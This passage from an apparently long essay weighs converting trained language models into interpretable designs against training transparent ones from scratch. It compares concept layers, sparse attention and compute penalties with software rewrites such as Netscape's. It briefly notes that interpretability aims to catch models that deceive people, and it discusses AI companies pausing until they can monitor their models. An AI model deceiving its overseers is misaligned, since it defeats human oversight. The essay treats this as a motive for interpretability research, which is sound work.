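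The MLPs also stay as dense as before. Transcoders can explain them, but training one for OLMo was too expensive for the team, so the attribution-graph results come only from GPT-2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need for an already trained model as the method's main limitation, but this matters little to anyone who already has one.

### Adding a concept layer

Steerling-8B's design can also be fitted to an existing model. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). They inserted a layer of named concepts just before the output, with unnamed neurons beside it to carry everything else, and fine-tuned the whole model. The concepts were the categories of the training data, such as the four types of story in a news collection, so there were very few.

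The unnamed neurons had so much capacity that the model could work without using the named ones. To prevent this, the team trained a small classifier to detect the concept from the unnamed neurons, and trained those neurons to make the classifier's predictions no better than chance. On news, switching on a concept then produced the right type of story 85% of the time, compared with 52% without this step. However, like Steerling-8B's independence loss, the classifier could detect only linear relationships.

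Sun and colleagues report that the converted model's text is about as fluent as an ordinary fine-tuned Llama's. They measured fluency by perplexity under the original Llama, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. On encyclopedia entries the converted model did slightly better, at 37.6 against 41.5. On restaurant and shop reviews it did noticeably worse, at 13.0 against 6.6, though its sentences may still be grammatical. That gap means the original Llama assigned each of its words about half the probability, on average, that it assigned to the fine-tuned model's words.

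A version that classifies text shows both the appeal of named concepts and a weakness in how it learned them. Switching off the "overpriced" neuron changed the model's classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive, and another model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices. But the concept labels used in training depended on whether the review was positive or negative. If a review was positive, the procedure set its score for every negative concept to zero, even if the customer had complained about the price. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, to the level of an ordinary model, but it also trained the "overpriced" neuron to respond partly to whether a review was negative overall.

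### Coverage and loss

| Conversion | Part of the network converted | Performance against the original |
|---|---|---|
| B-cosification, 12 image classifiers | Every layer | From 3.6 points lower to 1.9 higher, about equal on average |
| English explanations, Pythia-160M | Half of one transcoder, in one of 12 layers | Loss equal to 10–15% of the training |
| Sparse attention, OLMo-7B | All attention, no MLPs | Loss 2.25 → 2.29 |
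| Concept layer, Llama 3 8B | The last step before the output | Perplexity of generated text from 9% lower to 97% higher |

The conversion that changed the most of the network barely hurt performance, while one that changed a small part of a single layer did as much harm as deleting it. The kind of interpretability the researchers wanted mattered more than how much of the network they changed. B-cosification only has to make contributions traceable to the input, and sparse attention only has to show where information travels. Neither requires any unit to have a meaning that can be stated in a sentence, so training can produce any arrangement that works.

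The two language models' drops in performance can be roughly compared in terms of training compute. One model performs like a model 10% to 15% of the way through its training, which is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about 7 to 10. OLMo's loss rose by 0.04, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 if its loss falls with compute at the rate Guide Labs measured for small ordinary models. Yan and colleagues converted both attention and MLPs throughout GPT-2 Small, but in their largest test, on the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5, they replaced only one table.

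## How far the software record applies to neural networks

Converting a trained network is much like what Mozilla did with Gecko in 2015, when it changed a working system in place. Training a transparent design from random weights is closer to Netscape's decision to start over in 1998. Whether the lessons of those projects apply to neural networks depends on how similar networks are to programs, a question AI safety researchers were already debating in 2022.

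### The car and the elephant

*Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) compares two ways of getting something safe to ride: repairing a broken-down car, or studying a healthy elephant and tinkering with it until it behaves predictably. The car is a system that engineers assemble from parts they understand, such as logical rules and probability models. The elephant is a trained network, which works but which nobody understands.

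Krueger argued that if intelligent behaviour rests on simple principles, engineers should find it easier to build systems from those principles than to extract them from a network, especially as earlier AI research has suggested what some of them are. If there are no such principles, studying networks won't produce a readable and capable system either. He called the argument handwavy and claimed only that people should take building transparent systems seriously. He also accepted that interpretability tools might catch some dangerous models.

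Koen Holtman, commenting on the post, compared a deep network to a program written by an amateur who knew nothing about the subject and adjusted the code until it passed every test. Such a program might fail spectacularly on an input the tests left out. He said that people who work on provably safe software long ago gave up trying to prove existing code of this kind safe, and that the best way to get a readable program is to design it to be readable from the start.

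That advice assumes that somebody knows how to write the program properly, and John Wentworth replied that for AI nobody does. His version of the analogy replaces the broken car with something like the one in *The Flintstones*, which moves because the people inside it are running. In his version, researchers study the elephant to learn the mechanics and chemistry they would need to build an engine. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability harder too, because people would have to learn the missing principles from its tools. He added that most researchers gave a different reason for the work, to catch models that deceive people.

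Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised a possibility that Krueger's argument had left out: a network might consist of parts that people can recognise but could not have designed or assembled themselves, because the details are too subtle. Training with a lot of compute would then be the easier way to assemble them. Krueger replied that researchers would still have to extract the parts from the trained network. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, he noted that this kind of argument also assumes that people can reliably tell a good interpretation from a bad one.

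Later experiments give some support to both. Drori's pruning algorithm found a small, accurate circuit for a nonsense rule, so size and accuracy are not enough to identify a real circuit. But OpenAI's account of how a sparse model counts brackets correctly predicted mistakes by the whole model, so people can recognise a mechanism when they have a way to test it.

Another commenter, LawrenceC, conceded that nobody had yet extracted from a large network an algorithm that people couldn't have written more easily themselves. People could have written most of the circuits in the cases above more easily, since closing a string or adding 36 and 59 takes a line or two of code. But researchers chose these tasks because they were simple. Other researchers have since extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a network that plays better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters.

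### Whether a designed system would be readable

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) predicted that any model that matched GPT-4 at predicting human text would be hard to interpret at first, whatever its design, because it would have to represent so much of what people write about.

In the discussion below the post, 1a3orn added that a readable version of a network may exist even if no one can find it directly. For example, a decision tree can reproduce any ReLU network exactly, although the tree may be enormous. For many tasks, a method that builds trees from data would not find that tree in a reasonable time.

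A reader answered that people had written good chess programs by hand before neural networks became dominant. Stockfish played far better than any human before it first used deep learning in 2020. However, chess has fixed rules and clear results, so Stockfish's programmers could test every change by playing games. Programmers have no comparable test for whether a change improves a conversation program.

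Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, goes further and denies that the car would be easier to understand. He considers a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use the words that make this model seem easy to read. If someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the model would work exactly as before, and a reader would have to find out what each variable tracked in the world, just as they would have to find out what a neuron responds to.

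Names in source code are only labels too, and a compiler discards them. Programmers can usually trust them because whoever chose a name also wrote the code it describes. In the pneumonia model, the name "asthma" is equally reliable because the variable comes from the patient's record. The argument is strongest against models that learn their own variables, such as Steerling-8B, where a concept can carry information that its name doesn't describe.

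One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought the title too strong, because a model with five unlabelled variables is plainly easier to understand than one with 5,000. But this advantage may disappear at scale. According to another comment, logic and probability models could solve the problems that deep learning solves only if a program generated their structure, because there would be too much for people to write by hand. The result could have billions of unlabelled variables.

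OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques around a model mostly harness intelligence from the simpler and less interpretable process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This view fits Wentworth's side of the debate. If he is right, the simple principle behind these systems describes how to train a network, not what the trained network does.

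### What a replacement has to match

Bun's port to Rust had to pass nearly 1.4 million checks, and users still found 19 faults. A language model has no comparable test suite, because nobody has written down everything it should do, and the network itself is the only complete specification of its behaviour.

Developers can run the old network on as many inputs as they like and compare its answers with a replacement's, much as Mozilla compared its two style engines. But a differently built network will never give exactly the same probabilities, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. Average loss is a poor guide because it doesn't show how the harm is spread across tokens. When Draye and colleagues made OLMo-7B's attention sparse, its loss rose by 0.04. That could mean every prediction got slightly worse, or that 996 tokens in every 1,000 were unaffected and the loss on the other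 four rose by 10, which would divide the probability of the correct token by about 22,000.

The problem is smaller when people can check the results directly and don't need the old behaviour, as with a bank's credit-scoring model. Some of what language models do is like this, such as writing code, which people can test by running it. But for what a model should refuse and how it should word bad news, the old model's behaviour may be the only standard its users have.

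### Boundaries between parts

A transformer's engineers chose the boundaries between its parts. Its attention layers and MLPs pass on fixed-length lists of numbers. This connection is simpler than the one between Stylo and the rest of Firefox, and a new part is easy to fit into it.

Superposition leaves most of the numbers in a neural network without a clear meaning. Wentworth wrote in his exchange with Krueger that dividing a system into modules is of limited use if people can't say what the things passing between them represent. Paulo and Belrose replaced the MLP in one layer of Pythia with an English version. The replacement fitted perfectly in the MLP's place, but it did about as much harm as deleting the MLP.

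Networks also have an advantage over programs, because further training adapts the whole network to a changed part. This let Arya and colleagues change every layer of an image classifier and keep its accuracy about the same. When Mozilla put Stylo into Firefox, by contrast, engineers had to find and repair the hazards in the old C++ code around it themselves.

Adaptation removes the main safeguard of refactoring, which is that code outside the changed part stays the same. At most about half of the most important attention heads in GPT-2 were the same before and after its attention became sparse. A developer who converts one part of a network therefore has to retest the whole network.

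### Fixes and exceptions that nobody recorded

Spolsky's main worry about rewrites was that old code contains fixes whose purpose nobody wrote down. Weights contain something similar. A language model has learned that tyres are usually black, that muddy ones don't look black, and many other unlisted exceptions. At least one programmer once understood each fix in an old program, but nobody ever knew that most of the model's exceptions were there.

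Training a new model loses fewer of the exceptions the old one had learned than rewriting software does, because they came from training data that the developer normally still has. Netscape's programmers had to rediscover old bugs through months of use, while a new network can relearn old exceptions from the same examples. Retraining on the same data can also preserve mistakes. The additive model for pneumonia learned the same asthma pattern that the networks of the 1990s almost certainly had.

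A new design still needs enough capacity to store the exceptions. A design that prevents superposition may have to drop some features, as the toy networks without superposition did, and it is likely to drop rare ones first unless its developer makes the network wider. Average scores would hardly show the loss, although a rare feature could be the one that recognises an unusual attack.

Outsiders who download a model without its training data have only the weights to work from, so they have more reason than the model's developers to prefer converting or retrofitting it over starting again.

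### A lag instead of a halt

Netscape spent about two years with nothing new to sell. An AI developer that switched to a transparent design could avoid such a gap because it trains new models regularly anyway. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 base models it has trained since GPT-3.5, or about three a year. A developer could make its next model transparent and keep selling the previous one in the meantime, as Basecamp did with Classic. However, it would face a compute penalty with every new model.

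The growth of training compute makes it possible to express this penalty in time. Suppose that the largest training runs use C operations today and that this number grows by a factor of g each year. The largest runs t years ago then used C/gᵗ. A transparent model with a penalty of P, trained with C operations, only matches an ordinary model trained with C/P. The two are equal when gᵗ = P, so

years behind = log P / log g.

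The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, that leading language models have grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its summary of findings gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Compute penalty | Example | 4× growth | 5× growth | 6× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | OLMo-7B with sparse attention | 2.3 months | 2.0 months | 1.8 months |
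| 10 | GPT-4, if it ran on its autoencoder's reconstruction | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | Weight-sparse transformers, low estimate | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | Weight-sparse transformers, high estimate | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |

Each tenfold increase in the penalty adds about 1.4 years to the lag if compute grows fivefold a year, so even a penalty of 1,000 means a lag of only about 4.3 years. However, a developer could not easily shorten that lag by buying more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest known data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, training a weight-sparse equivalent of Grok 4 would occupy the whole site for 2.7 years with a penalty of 100, or 27 years with a penalty of 1,000.

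Designs that make less of the network readable have shorter lags. Guide Labs hasn't published a compute penalty for Steerling-8B, but a loss 1% to 5% too high would put it roughly six weeks to six months behind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* predicts that the concept module, now 4% of the weights, will fall below 1% in the largest models, though the rest of the network would stay opaque. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a more thorough design, with readable features inside the network. It saves memory by using a fixed formula instead of large learned dictionaries of features, and reports a "modest interpretability tax". That result is for a model about the size of GPT-2, and nobody knows whether the tax would stay modest in a much larger one.

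#### If growth slows

The lag stays constant only while compute keeps growing at the same rate. Part of that growth has come from training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else made up for it, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, and the lags for penalties of 100 and 1,000 would lengthen to 3.6 and 5.4 years. If compute only doubled each year, they would be 6.6 and 10 years.

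#### Better training methods

The formula includes compute but does not include improvements in how developers use it. An ordinary model from 2.9 years ago used a hundredth of today's compute and older training methods. A transparent model that could use today's methods would therefore be less than 2.9 years behind.

A given gap in loss may now mean a much shorter delay. Cotra and colleagues calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A model whose loss was 0.05 higher than theirs would have been 2.3 years behind at the old rate but about four months behind at the new one. The faster progress helps a transparent design catch up only if the new methods work on it too. If they don't, the gap in loss will grow faster than before.

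#### Reinforcement learning and running costs

OpenAI measured the penalty for weight-sparse models at equal pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in another context that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two models with the same loss could respond differently to that stage. Reinforcement learning also involves generating a great many answers, so a model that takes a lot of compute to run also takes a lot to train this way.

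Running costs are the most serious omission. The penalty that Gao and colleagues estimated for weight-sparse transformers applies to every answer as well as to training. A hospital or a court might tolerate a lag of three or four years, but paying a hundred times as much for each answer would rule out most uses. Computing power per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would take about 12 to 17 years for a weight-sparse model to become as cheap to run as an equally capable ordinary model is today.

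#### What competitors do

A lag matters mainly because other developers keep going. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Companies with ordinary models would then have to wait at a limit, and a company with a transparent design could catch up. It might also reach the milestone sooner, since its model would be easier to understand. Netscape had no such protection when it rewrote its browser, and Microsoft released two new versions of Internet Explorer in the meantime.
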